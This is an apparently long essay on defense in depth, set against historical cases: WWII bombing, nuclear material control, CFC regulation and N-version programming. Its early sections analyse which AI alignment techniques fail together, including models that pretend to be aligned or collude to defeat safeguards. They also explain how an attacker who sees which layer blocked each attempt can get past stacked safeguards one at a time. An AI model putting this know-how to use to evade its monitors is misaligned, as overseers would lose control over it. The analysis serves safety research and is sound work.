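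Dung and Mai conclude that AI researchers should often prefer a technique with unusual weaknesses to a more reliable one that fails in the same conditions as existing techniques. Suppose the existing safeguard fails in 10% of cases. If a new safeguard fails in 5% of cases, all of them cases where the existing one also fails, then both fail 5% of the time. If it instead fails in 30% of cases, but independently of the existing one, both fail only 3% of the time.

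### Seven alignment techniques against seven failure modes

Dung and Mai tried to find out which AI safeguards fail together. They chose seven techniques for making models behave as intended and seven failure modes, meaning conditions in which a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing.

Developers can add three of the techniques to their existing training at little expense. In learning from human feedback, people rate a model's outputs, and the model is trained to produce more of the kind they rate highly. Learning from AI feedback replaces some or all of those people with another model that follows written principles. In weak-to-strong generalization, a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model, in the hope that the model will outperform the supervisor.

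The other four differ more. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. Representation engineering looks for patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty, and alters those patterns. Scientist AI is a proposed system that would explain observations and answer questions without pursuing its own goals. In iterated amplification, a person breaks a hard task into easier ones for weaker AIs, trains them on the combined result, and repeats.

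The failure modes are:

- **Cost:** developers are unwilling or unable to accept the expense or loss of performance.
- **Capability:** AI becomes extremely capable, or improves in sudden jumps.
- **Deception:** models start pretending to be aligned early in their development.
- **Collusion:** AI systems cooperate to defeat the safeguard.
- **Emergent misalignment:** training on something narrow, such as writing insecure code, produces bad behavior in many other areas.
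- **Evaluation:** judging a piece of work is not much easier than doing it.
- **Generalization:** a model behaves well in training but dangerously in new situations.

Dung and Mai judged each pairing by reasoning from how the technique works and from published research, without running experiments. In their verdicts below, "yes" means the technique is prone to the failure mode, and a question mark means they found the answer unclear.

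| Technique | Cost | Capability | Deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Evaluation | Generalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| AI feedback | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Weak-to-strong | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Debate | ? | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Representation engineering | no | no | yes | no | no | no | yes |
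| Scientist AI | yes | ? | no | ? | no | no | no |
| Iterated amplification | yes | no | no | no | no | no | yes |

Some verdicts have better support than others. Human feedback resists collusion because no second AI takes part in the rating. It is vulnerable when AI is highly capable because people can't reward true statements they can't check. The verdict that AI feedback is prone to emergent misalignment is more of a guess. The original experiments mainly used OpenAI models, and the public does not know whether OpenAI trained them with AI feedback, so Dung and Mai argued from its similarity to human feedback. For debate, they relied on mathematical proofs that honest strategies win under idealized assumptions. They doubted that debate would work at every level of capability, since a gorilla could not judge an argument between two humans.

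The three cheap techniques share five of the seven weaknesses, and two of them share six. Dung and Mai trace this overlap to the standard training process, in which a model learns from a mass of text and developers then adjust it with examples and feedback. Fitting into that process makes the techniques cheap but also gives them most of the same weaknesses. In Rausand's terms, the coupling factor is a common design. Companies under competitive pressure have good reason to choose cheap techniques, so they are most likely to combine the safeguards that are most likely to fail together.

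Debate and representation engineering look much better as a pair. Debate resists deception, which representation engineering is prone to, and representation engineering resists capability growth, collusion, emergent misalignment and hard evaluation. Only dangerous generalization defeats both, and it affects every technique except Scientist AI. Dung and Mai therefore call for more research on combining the two, though they knew of no highly capable general system trained with debate.

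That result holds only if the conditions arise one at a time. If models both deceive and collude, collusion can defeat debate while deception defeats representation engineering. The two conditions would plausibly occur together, because a model that hides its aims from its developers has a motive to cooperate with another model that does the same. Cost doesn't fit the scheme well either, because a cheap second technique can't make up for an expensive one that the developer never adopted.

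The text is also inconsistent with the table, in both the October 2025 preprint and the version in the July 2026 conference proceedings. According to the text, iterated amplification may be prone to deception and collusion, but the table lists it as prone to neither. If the text is right, iterated amplification has four weaknesses instead of two. The text also describes high capability as a failure mode for Scientist AI, but the table marks this as unclear.

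Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory and highly uncertain. They considered only a sample of techniques and failure modes. They left out monitoring, adversarial testing and governance controls, which they regard as promising additional layers because they differ so much from the techniques studied. A "yes" in the table means only that the chance of failure is non-negligible. Nobody can calculate *b* from the table, and measuring how often AI safeguards fail together takes experiments.

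The science journalism site Foom put the findings more strongly, writing that the usual methods all tend to fail together in certain foreseeable scenarios. Dung told the site that there had been little systematic thinking about what defense in depth would mean for AI, although Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI all mention it in their safety documents.

The analysis bears on the case for a pause, because Dung and Mai observe that capability growth may defeat most of the techniques and that political levers over AI development could therefore be "enormously valuable". A verified pause would stop new training runs from producing the sudden jumps in capability that weaken several techniques at once. It could also reduce the competitive pressure that makes expensive techniques unattractive. A pause would therefore act on two shared causes of failure and also be a barrier itself. It would not make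 existing models less deceptive or improve how they generalize unless researchers used the time to solve those problems.

### Adversaries that look for the gaps

All the arithmetic so far assumes that hazards arrive at random. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* describes the holes in Reason's metaphor as opening and closing at random, and says the metaphor draws attention to "randomness, as opposed to deliberate action". It therefore suits accidents such as medication errors better than deliberate acts such as burglary.

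Delaney argues that an intelligent adversary can probe every layer of defense and attack each at its weakest point. Above some level of skill, the attacker can get through any number of weak layers with little extra effort. His example is a state-backed hacking team that can use software flaws nobody else knows about. He thinks no number of consumer-grade firewalls and antivirus programs would stop such a team, so a defender would do better with one highly secure layer. The point is especially relevant to AI scenarios, where the adversary will often be a powerful state or a superhuman AI.

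Layered safeguards can be much weaker against an attacker who can tell which layer stopped each attempt. Suppose ten independent layers each let through one attack in ten. An attacker who learns only whether the whole attack succeeded needs ten billion attempts on average. One who can see which layer stopped each attempt, and can keep whatever worked against the earlier layers, needs about ten attempts per layer, or 100 in total. An eleventh layer would multiply the first attacker's work by ten but add only about ten attempts to the second's. Either attacker would need about a million attempts to get past a single layer that let through one attack in a million.

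The layers in this example are independent in the ordinary sense, but an attacker who can learn still defeats them if the attacker gets feedback about each layer and the trick that works against one layer doesn't spoil the trick that works against another. A defender can try to prevent both conditions, for example by giving the same refusal message whichever layer blocked the request, and can cut off users after a few suspicious attempts. These measures are less useful against someone who has stolen a model and can practice on it in private.

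Delaney adds that more layers make a system harder to understand as a whole. The people responsible for it are more likely to overlook a mistake, and the interactions between layers can give an attacker new openings.

### How redundancy can backfire

Added layers can also reduce security without an attacker as skilled as Delaney's. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, experts told the US Congress that nuclear facilities needed more guards and patrols. Scott Sagan replied in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that more guards might produce less security. His three reasons were common-mode error, social shirking and overcompensation.

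Common-mode error means that an added safeguard can fail in a way that makes the whole system fail. A corrupt guard, for instance, can let a thief past the other guards. If each guard had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being corrupt, a force of ten would have about a 1% chance of containing at least one corrupt guard, and a force of fifty nearly 5%. Past some size, another guard could add more danger than protection.

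Shirking happens when people work less hard because they expect someone else to catch what they miss. Redundant checks resemble the best-shot games of Hirshleifer and Varian, since one alert checker is enough. Experimenters found the most free riding in those games. Suppose a lone reviewer misses 10% of faults. Two independent reviewers who both kept up that standard would together miss only 1%. If each relaxed until they missed a third of the faults, the pair would miss 11%, more than the lone reviewer.

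People overcompensate when they respond to better protection by taking more risk. In the earlier example, with *b* = 10%, a second layer cuts joint failure from 10% to 1.81%. An owner who then ran the dangerous operation five and a half times as often would expect as many failures as before. An AI developer might similarly release a more capable model than it otherwise would because it had added an extra monitor.

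Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, agreed that it is wrong to treat guards like redundant machine parts that have no effect on one another's performance. He thought the problem arises in virtually any system where someone decides how many people to assign to a critical task. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a simple security force as it grew, and the results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses, including common-mode error. The simulation used Sagan's assumptions about behavior, so it can show that those assumptions lead to backfiring but not how often real organizations behave that way. Adding a second software filter does not change how the first one runs, but the teams that maintain the two filters might put in less effort.

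### What imperfect layers still add

A correlated layer still reduces risk. Even if half of all failures share a cause, adding a second layer cuts the chance of complete failure from 10% to 5.25%. The beta-factor model can also overstate the risk for large stacks because it assumes, as Rausand notes, that a failure affects either one item or all of them. Suppose a shared cause with a 1% probability defeats six of ten layers, and the other four still fail independently 10% of the time each. The chance that this cause leads to complete failure is then one in a million, compared with one in a hundred if it defeated all ten. The protection therefore depends on whether at least a few layers differ enough to survive the shared cause. Delaney accepts that less correlated layers could be very useful even if each has only a small chance of blocking an attack.

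He also credits layers with benefits that a joint failure rate doesn't measure. A military outpost that can't stop an invading army can still delay it, raise the alarm and use up some of its resources. A weak monitor might do the same for an AI developer. If it catches a model trying to get around a restriction, the developer learns that training has failed and can examine the other safeguards before a worse incident. Zio lists a form of this practice, special tests on redundant parts after one has failed, among the defenses against dependent failures. The warning is useful only if someone acts on it and the other safeguards hold in the meantime.

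The strongest reply is that a developer's argument for relying on one excellent safeguard may be wrong. In the beta-factor example, a single safeguard beats ten layers if it fails less than 1% of the time. Suppose a proof puts its chance of failure at one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the proof contains a serious error, in which case the safeguard fails 10% of the time. The real chance of failure is then about one in a thousand, nearly all of it from the possible error. A backup that fails 10% of the time, for unrelated reasons, would reduce it to about one in ten thousand.

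Delaney still prefers one strong, simple argument that a superintelligence is safe, with every step easy to check, to many vague ones. He concedes that such arguments are hard to come by and may contain unnoticed flaws. An argument that ten layers are independent may contain them too. If *b* is equally likely to be 10% or zero, the expected rate of joint failure is 0.5%, fifty million times the rate if the layers were independent.

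Chip control would also rest on the claim that dangerous models need more advanced chips than anyone could gather in secret. If that claim is wrong, a larger inspection force and a tighter export rule might both fail, because both depend on it. Monitoring what models do and protecting the targets a misused model might attack would not depend on it.

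## Historical attempts to control one critical input

Planners have often acted on the belief that an opponent, or an industry, can't do without some input. The Allies did so when they bombed German industry in the Second World War, and governments did so when they tried to stop the spread of nuclear weapons and when they phased out the gases that damage the ozone layer. All three attempts are well documented, and each can be judged by whether the input was necessary, had no close substitute, came from few sources, leaked too little to matter and stayed under control for long enough.

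### Harris and the "panacea targets"

Arthur Harris led Bomber Command, the British heavy bomber force, from early 1942. He wanted to destroy Germany's industrial cities one after another, a policy known as area bombing. He used the term "panacea targets" for narrower choices, such as oil plants and ball-bearing factories, much as people use "silver bullets" in the dispute over AI.

The case for narrow targets came largely from economists. *War of attrition* (Harrison and Voth, 2025) traces it to Wassily Leontief, who had built tables showing how much each industry buys from every other. American planners used this approach to look for goods that many kinds of war production needed. The Enemy Objectives Unit, a group of economists in London, worked out criteria for choosing between sets of targets, as a former member recalls in the CIA's *Waging Economic Warfare London*.

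Harris had practical reasons for his distrust. Kudrycz's *A Practical Prophet?* reports his complaints that planners could not agree on the right panacea, that earlier attacks on such targets had gone disastrously, and that many of the targets were hard even to find. *Unrepentant Fighter*, The Spectator's 1947 review of his memoirs, quotes an official American judgment that Harris and his staff had a low opinion of economic intelligence and a strong belief in German industry's power to recover. The difficulty of finding targets affects whether anyone can control an input. Even if the bombs hit, whether that control would matter depends on industry's power to recover, which differed between ball bearings and oil.

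### Ball bearings and oil

Ball bearings let the moving parts of engines, vehicles and machine tools turn with little friction. In 1943 about half of Germany's supply came from plants around one town, Schweinfurt. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey (1945), an official study based on captured records and interviews with German leaders, agreed with the bombing planners that German war production required an adequate supply of them.

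On August 17, 1943, 200 American bombers attacked Schweinfurt and 36 did not return. The town's output in September was 35% of its earlier level. In a second raid on October 14, the Americans lost 62 of 228 bombers, and another 138 returned damaged. They stopped sending bombers deep into Germany without fighter escort and did not attack Schweinfurt again for four months.

During the interval, the Germans gave one official unlimited power to requisition workers and materials, began spreading production over more sites, redesigned equipment to take other kinds of bearing and drew on large stocks. The bombs had damaged buildings far more than the machines inside them. Some factories were so short of bearings that they sent motorcycle messengers to Schweinfurt to collect them in dispatch cases. Despite further raids, output returned to its old level by the autumn of 1944. The United States Strategic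 Bombing Survey found no evidence that the attacks measurably affected essential war production.

The Allied bombing campaign against German oil began in May 1944. Germany got most of its fuel from synthetic plants, which used mainly coal. Thirteen of these plants produced nearly all its aviation gasoline, and three newer ones produced the rest. Romanian and Hungarian oil had supplied about a quarter of Germany's liquid fuel in 1943, but Soviet troops occupied Romania's oilfields in August 1944. The synthetic plants' total output fell from 316,000 tons a month when the attacks began to 107,000 in June and 17,000 in September. Their output of aviation gasoline fell from 175,000 tons in April to 30,000 in July and 5,000 in September.

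The Germans repaired these plants as energetically as they had repaired Schweinfurt, using up to 350,000 workers. The largest plant, Leuna, was partly running again about ten days after the first attack. But the bombers returned each time, attacking Leuna 22 times and dropping 18,328 tons of bombs, compared with about 12,000 tons in the whole campaign against the bearing plants. Leuna's output averaged 9% of capacity from the first attack to the end of the war. The complex was also too large to break up and disperse easily.

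Germany's fuel consumption exceeded production from May 1944, and the country had nearly exhausted its stocks six months later. The air force cut pilot training. When the German army attacked in the Ardennes in December, it had too little fuel for the operation and counted on capturing Allied supplies. In early 1945 the Germans massed 1,200 tanks to contain a Soviet bridgehead on the Vistula, but they ran out of gasoline and the Soviets overran them.

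The oil plants also supplied other industries. Two synthetic plants made 60% of Germany's nitrogen, which it needed for explosives and fertilizer, and Leuna provided the hydrogen for the largest synthetic rubber plant. By the end of 1944 monthly nitrogen output had fallen from about 75,000 tons to 20,000, and munitions makers were packing shells with rock salt to stretch their explosives. This was a common-cause failure for Germany, because supplies that looked separate depended on the same few sites.

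### Olson's argument about substitution

In 1962 the economist Mancur Olson explained why attacks on "essential" goods so often disappoint. The economic historian Mark Harrison sets out Olson's reasoning in a VoxEU column. Olson held that no good is essential in itself, because only some of its uses are. German manufacturers had fitted ball bearings in many places where plain bearings would have worked. After the raids they switched to plain bearings there, kept the ball bearings for the uses that needed them, and moved labor and capital into rebuilding. Planners who used input-output tables missed this because the tables were built on fixed proportions, which implied that losing a third of the bearings would mean losing a third of everything made with them.

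Large cuts in supply leave little room for substitution, even where users have been wasteful. Schweinfurt made half of Germany's ball bearings, and its output fell by 65%. If the other plants held steady, national output fell by about a third, and Germany could meet every essential need without touching its stocks as long as those needs took up less than two-thirds of normal supply. But by September 1944, the synthetic fuel plants were making only 3% as much aviation gasoline as in April. Once stocks ran out, the air force could have managed on that only if essential flying made up no more than 3% of its normal activity.

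Olson himself gave German synthetic oil as the exception. He held that substitution works when a country is rich enough to have many inessential uses for a good and when the attack interrupts only part of the supply. German fuel met neither condition by late 1944. Synthetic oil was also already a substitute, which Germany had developed before the war because it had so little natural oil. Econlib's *War and the Economic Concept of Substitution* applies the lesson of Schweinfurt to present-day sanctions and export restrictions, on the grounds that few goods lack a substitute. Olson's exception suggests that the effect of a restriction also depends on how much of the supply it removes and for how long.

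### Was Harris wrong about oil?

In the last winter of the war, Charles Portal, the head of the Royal Air Force, pressed Harris to prioritize oil, and Harris resisted. Kudrycz writes that after the war it appeared Portal had probably been right. Harris later called the triumph of the oil offensive "complete and indisputable", according to The Spectator. He maintained that he had attacked oil whenever he could. The historian Tami Biddle, interviewed in *Arthur Harris*, regards what an earlier and fuller commitment to oil would have achieved as one of the great counterfactuals.

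The critique had been sounder a few years earlier. The British tried to bomb oil plants in 1940, but they lost too many aircraft by day and couldn't find the targets at night. By 1944, long-range fighters were escorting the bombers and had worn down the German air force, and far more bombs were available. Oil was probably already a good target in 1940, but nobody could bomb it effectively. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey notes that a target attacked with poor results in 1943 might have yielded major returns in 1944 because the attack would have been so much heavier. The same may be true of ball bearings. The raids on Schweinfurt interrupted production only briefly and partially, so their failure doesn't show what a sustained interruption would have done.

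Harrison and Voth are more skeptical about oil. They call the hope that destroying a few critical industries would halt war production a "wish dream". They give much of the credit for the final collapse to attacks on railways, canals and bridges, which took more than a quarter of the Allied bombing effort. Their best evidence comes from a British survey of 31 German railway districts in 1944. Shipments fell sharply in the 23 districts the Allies bombed and did not fall in the others, and arms production declined a month or two after shipments did. Solly Zuckerman, who headed the survey, had argued during the war for attacking transport, so he had a stake in the result. The comparison between districts is still better evidence than the opinions of German officials on either side.

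Harrison and Voth also think that bombing succeeded economically only in combination with the blockade and the land war. A fuel shortage makes an air force lose battles only if an enemy is fighting it. Harrison (2023), in *Economic Warfare*, draws the general lesson from both world wars that economic and military measures complement each other.

The oil campaign was decisive for Germany's fuel supply and was one of several causes of the country's defeat. Harris was wrong if he meant that no single input could matter so much. He had a better case if he meant that attacking one would not win the war alone, though he claimed that his own policy of area bombing would. Area bombing did worse on the measure that he and Portal both cared about. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey concluded that the British city raids before the autumn of 1944 did not substantially affect German war production.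 British analysts compared 21 heavily bombed towns with 14 largely untouched ones and estimated the loss of war production at 6%. Because the attack was spread over a whole economy, the Germans could shift most of the damage onto civilians.

### Why nuclear controls concentrate on material

A nuclear weapon needs a material that can sustain an explosive chain reaction, in which each splitting atom releases neutrons that split more atoms. In practice, this material is plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Natural uranium doesn't work because only about 0.7% of it is uranium-235, the form that splits readily. Enrichment plants raise that share, and weapons designers prefer about 90%. Plutonium forms inside a reactor when the common form of uranium absorbs neutrons, and a reprocessing plant then separates it chemically from the used fuel.

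Making the fissile material, enriched uranium or plutonium, is the hardest part of building a nuclear bomb. More than four-fifths of the money spent on the wartime American Manhattan Project went to the sites that produced this material, and about 4% went to the Los Alamos laboratory, which designed the weapons. In the 1960s an American weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public sources, and they produced a credible design. Governments therefore had little hope of containing the knowledge and concentrated on controlling the material.

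The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, allows five countries to have nuclear weapons. The other parties promise not to acquire them and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check their nuclear material. The agency's inspectors work like auditors. For each part of a plant they compute

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

A large positive result may mean that someone has removed material. The agency compares the result with a "significant quantity", the approximate amount with which it can't rule out that someone could make a bomb. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium.

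Measurement error limits how well accounting can detect stolen plutonium. Suppose a large reprocessing plant handles 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and measures the balance with a standard error of 1%, or 80 kilograms. If inspectors accept false alarms 5% of the time, they can be 95% sure of catching a theft only if it exceeds about 3.3 standard errors, or 264 kilograms, which is enough for about 33 bombs. Inspectors therefore take balances more often than once a year and add seals, cameras and unannounced visits, which don't depend on weighing everything exactly.

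### Iraq, North Korea and Pakistan

Iraq joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and let inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check the nuclear material it declared. During the 1980s it also ran a large secret program to enrich uranium, some of it at the same research center that the inspectors visited. They found the program only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. Iraq had accounted correctly for the material it declared, but the inspectors had little authority to look elsewhere. In 1997 the IAEA adopted a model agreement, the Additional Protocol, that gives inspectors wider access and more information about a country's whole nuclear industry, but it binds only countries that accept it.

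Even so, Iraq was badly slowed by the difficulty of getting material. After years of work and vast expense, it had enriched far less uranium than a bomb needs. In 1990 it planned to seize the enriched fuel in its safeguarded research reactors instead, but the war interrupted that plan.

North Korea defeated the controls in a different way. In 1992 it declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on one occasion, but inspectors analyzed samples from the plant and concluded that it had separated plutonium several times. North Korea then refused them access to two suspected waste sites and threatened to leave the treaty. A deal with the United States froze its plutonium production from 1994 until the deal collapsed in 2002. North Korea expelled the inspectors, announced its withdrawal from the treaty in January 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Other governments had more than a decade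 of warning but did not find a penalty or an offer strong enough to stop the program for good.

Pakistan never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the International Atomic Energy Agency had no right to inspect all its plants. In the 1970s the engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan took designs for centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium, from a Dutch company where he had worked. Pakistan bought many of the parts from European suppliers, enriched its own uranium and tested nuclear weapons in 1998. Khan's network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. The spread of these machines weakened control over enriched uranium, because each country that had them could become a new source.

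Pakistan's case also shows that a government that controls an input can relax enforcement when it has other aims. The United States cut off aid to Pakistan in 1979 because of the enrichment program, then resumed it after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, when it needed Pakistan's help.

### How much credit material control deserves

In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine have them today. This is good evidence that something limited their spread, but much weaker evidence about which measures were responsible.

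Japan is the clearest case against giving most of the credit to material control. It owns tons of separated plutonium, has an enrichment plant and could probably build a weapon quickly, yet it has not done so. The United States' promise to defend it and strong public opposition to nuclear weapons explain its restraint better than any shortage of material. Germany also has the industry to build a bomb and an ally that makes one less necessary. South Africa built six weapons, then dismantled them after its security and politics changed. Norms probably help too, since a weapons program would break a treaty promise that nearly every country has made.

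Material control looks more important for countries that want a weapon but have weaker industries. Libya bought centrifuge parts from Khan but gave up in 2003 without getting an enrichment plant working. South Korea abandoned its program in the 1970s when the United States pressed France to cancel the sale of a reprocessing plant and also put the alliance in question. It may be impossible to say which of the two stopped South Korea, because the shortage of material delayed the program and gave Washington time to use the alliance as a threat.

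The balance also depends on the risk. A terrorist group has no alliance to protect, may not fear retaliation and can't build an enrichment plant. It can't make a nuclear bomb unless someone gives or sells it the material or it steals some. Material control is therefore close to decisive against nuclear terrorism. It does almost nothing about the roughly 12,000 warheads that already exist, for which deterrence and arms control matter far more.

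The amount of fissile material needed for a bomb has stayed fairly stable. The bomb dropped on Nagasaki used about 6 kilograms of plutonium, and modern designs need only modestly less. Methods of producing fissile material have improved much more. Early American uranium enrichment plants were among the largest buildings in the world and used enormous amounts of power, whereas a centrifuge plant can fit inside an ordinary industrial building. This makes production easier to hide and has weakened controls over time.

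### The treaty on ozone-depleting gases

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases once used in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs would drift into the upper atmosphere, break down and release chlorine that destroys ozone, which shields living things from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica in 1985. Two years later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which initially required a 50% cut in CFCs. Later amendments required developed countries to stop production by 1996 and developing countries by 2010, with small exemptions.

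The CFC industry was unusually easy to regulate. Five companies made all the CFCs produced in the United States, and one of them, DuPont, made about a quarter of the world's supply. DuPont at first opposed limits, but it had the research capacity to develop replacements and could expect to sell them once the law removed cheaper CFCs from the market. It supported international limits from 1986 and announced in 1988 that it would stop making CFCs.

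Substitutes helped the effort to control CFCs, whereas in Germany they had undermined the Allies' attempt to stop weapons production. Plain bearings let the Germans keep making weapons, while a new refrigerant let people keep their food cold without CFCs. A substitute weakens a control if it lets the harm continue, and strengthens it if it preserves only the benefit. Some of the early CFC substitutes did a little of both, because they still damaged ozone, though much less. Others spared the ozone but warmed the climate, and governments agreed in 2016 to reduce those as well.

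The Montreal Protocol used trade rules to deal with countries that might have stayed out and taken over the CFC market. From 1990 parties could not import CFCs from countries outside the treaty, and from 1993 they could not export CFCs to them. A country that refused to join lost its suppliers and most of its customers. Developing countries got ten extra years to switch and a fund to pay the added cost. These terms changed the weakest-link problem, because the most reluctant government now had more to lose by staying out than by joining. Every member of the United Nations had ratified the treaty by 2009.

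Governments reported that world production of CFCs fell from more than a million tons a year in the late 1980s to almost nothing. Scientists could check those reports by measuring CFCs in the atmosphere. In 2018 Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and colleagues reported that the concentration of CFC-11, used mainly in foam, was falling much more slowly than expected. They calculated that emissions had risen by about 13,000 tons a year after 2012, or roughly 25%, although reported production was close to zero.

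Measurements in South Korea and Japan then traced at least 40 to 60% of the increase to eastern China. An environmental group found foam makers there who used CFC-11 because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives. The Chinese government tightened enforcement, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen back to about their 2008 to 2012 level. The cheating had gone on for several years before anyone published evidence of it, but most of it then stopped within about a year.

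That delay did limited damage, since the extra emissions were only about 4% of CFC-11's peak annual emissions and the harm to ozone rises roughly in proportion to the amount released. In a nuclear program, diverting 4% of the material could supply the first bomb. The treaty also could do little about CFCs that had already been produced. Old refrigerators and foam still contain them, and the gases stay in the atmosphere for decades, so scientists don't expect the ozone layer over Antarctica to return to its 1980 state until about 2066.

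### Selection and hindsight

These cases are a poor guide to how often single-input controls succeed, because people remember successes better than failures. Suppose governments made 100 such attempts and 20 worked. If writers discussed 80% of the successes but only 20% of the failures, they would discuss 16 of each, and a reader would conclude that the method works half the time.

Germany tried to starve Britain by sinking merchant ships. Harrison recounts on VoxEU that British food imports had fallen by half by 1942, but calories per person stayed about the same. Harrison and Voth explain that the government paid farmers to plow up grassland for crops and that people ate more bread and potatoes. The Allied air forces bombed submarine yards with little result. They also attacked aircraft factories, but output was higher in the month after the heaviest raids than in the month before. Japan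 really did need the oil that the United States cut off in 1941, and it responded by attacking Pearl Harbor.

A second kind of selection makes the record look worse than it should. If nobody tried a control that would have been decisive, there is no case to study, and if a control worked early, the danger may never have appeared. Governments also choose which controls to attempt. They signed the Montreal Protocol partly because replacements for ozone-depleting chemicals looked affordable, so its success is weak evidence about controlling an input that has no substitutes.

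Hindsight also affects which targets are called "decisive". In September 1940 a British minister wrongly claimed that bombers had already hit 90% of Germany's synthetic oil production with devastating effect. If the 1944 oil campaign had failed, historians might now cite oil, along with ball bearings, as a target whose importance planners overestimated. A fairer test is whether planners could have known beforehand that oil was the better target. They were right that Germany needed bearings and that production was concentrated, but they did not know how large the stocks were or how many uses could do without bearings. Those facts decided the result, and planners could in principle have learned them.

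The table below applies the five conditions to the three cases and lists bearings and oil separately. For the bombing campaigns, "few sources" refers to the number of sites the Allies had to hit, because they could not ask the suppliers to cooperate.

| Condition | Ball bearings, 1943 | Oil, 1944–45 | Plutonium and enriched uranium | CFCs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Necessary | Yes, but only for some uses | Yes, for aircraft, tanks and trucks | Yes, for any nuclear weapon | Yes, for most of the ozone loss |
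| No close substitute | No: plain bearings, redesign | Mostly met | Met for material; countries can make their own | Mostly met: replacements did much less harm to ozone |
| Few sources | Half of output in one town | 13 main plants, plus oilfields | Few at first; more as centrifuges spread | Few large producers |
| Leakage small enough | No: about two-thirds of supply remained, plus stocks | Yes by September 1944 | Mixed: a few kilograms matter | Yes: the cheating did limited damage |
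| Lasted long enough | No: a four-month gap | Yes, through repeated attacks | Mixed: long delays, some failures | Yes so far, with one known lapse |
| Result | No measurable effect on essential production | Decisive for fuel; one of several causes of defeat | Near decisive against terrorists; partial against states | Decisive for new production; old stocks remain |

Like CFCs, advanced chips come from few producers, and like fissile material, they can do great harm if even a small amount leaks. But nuclear inspectors have a stable threshold for how much material a weapon requires, while the number of chips needed to train a dangerous model keeps falling as algorithms improve. DuPont eventually cooperated with limits on CFCs, but similar cooperation is harder to expect from AI developers because a ban on training frontier models would leave them without a replacement product as close as the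 new refrigerants were to the old ones.

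## Experiments and accident records on joint failure

The best-known measurement of how often separate safeguards fail together comes from software. In N-version programming, separate programmers write N programs for the same task. A computer runs them all on each input and accepts the majority answer. If the programmers all make different mistakes, that answer should almost always be right.

Engineers took the idea of redundant software from hardware, where duplicate parts tend to wear out at different times. Programs fail because of mistakes in their design, and *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* cautions that the benefits of redundant hardware do not automatically carry over to them. Some supporters of N-version programming nevertheless expected it to make careful testing less necessary, and one suggestion was to buy the programs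 by mail order from hobbyists.

### Twenty-seven programs for one task

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson gave one specification to 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine. Each student wrote a program that formed part of a simple anti-missile system. The program read simulated radar echoes and decided whether to launch an interceptor by checking 15 conditions, such as whether a set of echoes fitted inside a circle of a given size.

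The students were told not to discuss the project with one another. Before entering the experiment, each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that a shared set would not remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran the 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests. They counted a failure if a program crashed or any of its 241 outputs differed from the reference.

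The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the tests, and the worst failed on just under 1%. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 of the tests. At least three failed on 704 of those, and eight of the 27 failed on each of two tests.

Some coincidences would occur even if the failures were independent. To find out how many, Knight and Leveson used each program's own failure rate to calculate *P*, the chance that two or more programs fail on the same test:

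*P* = 1 − (chance that none fails) − (chance that exactly one fails)

The measured failure rates imply about 127 such tests in a million, so the real number was about ten times what independence predicts. Knight and Leveson expressed the gap as

*z* = (*K* − *nP*) / √(*nP*(1 − *P*))

where *K* is the number of tests with joint failures and *n* is the number of tests. The result was 100.51, which means that the count lay about 100 standard deviations above the prediction. A value of 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level.

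The programmers had made some of the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. More than one, when checking whether three points lay on a straight line, forgot one of the two ways they can. About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Different backgrounds did not prevent shared faults. One program from Virginia and one from Irvine failed together 325 times, and the student with the most experience of this kind of programming had several faults in common with others.

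Knight and Leveson offered two main explanations. Some parts of a problem may be hard for everyone, and the students named similar parts as the most difficult. Testing may also catch individual slips more easily than common misunderstandings, so shared faults make up more of the faults that remain. If the second explanation is right, a developer who tests and improves each safeguard separately will make all of them fail less often, but the remaining failures will mostly be shared ones.

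Voting still helped a great deal. Single programs failed on about 700 tests in a million on average, while groups of three that decided by majority vote failed on about 40. If the failures had been independent, the groups would have failed on about one. Voting cut failures roughly 17-fold, instead of the more than 600-fold that independence would have given. In the beta-factor model, that corresponds to 5% to 6% of failures having a shared cause.

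### The dispute over the result

Algirdas Avizienis, a leading supporter of N-version programming at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and three of his former students argued that Knight and Leveson had measured casual classroom programming, and that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults before the programs entered use. They cited their own experiment with six programs, in which the programmers removed 82 faults before the acceptance tests and only one pair of those faults was identical.

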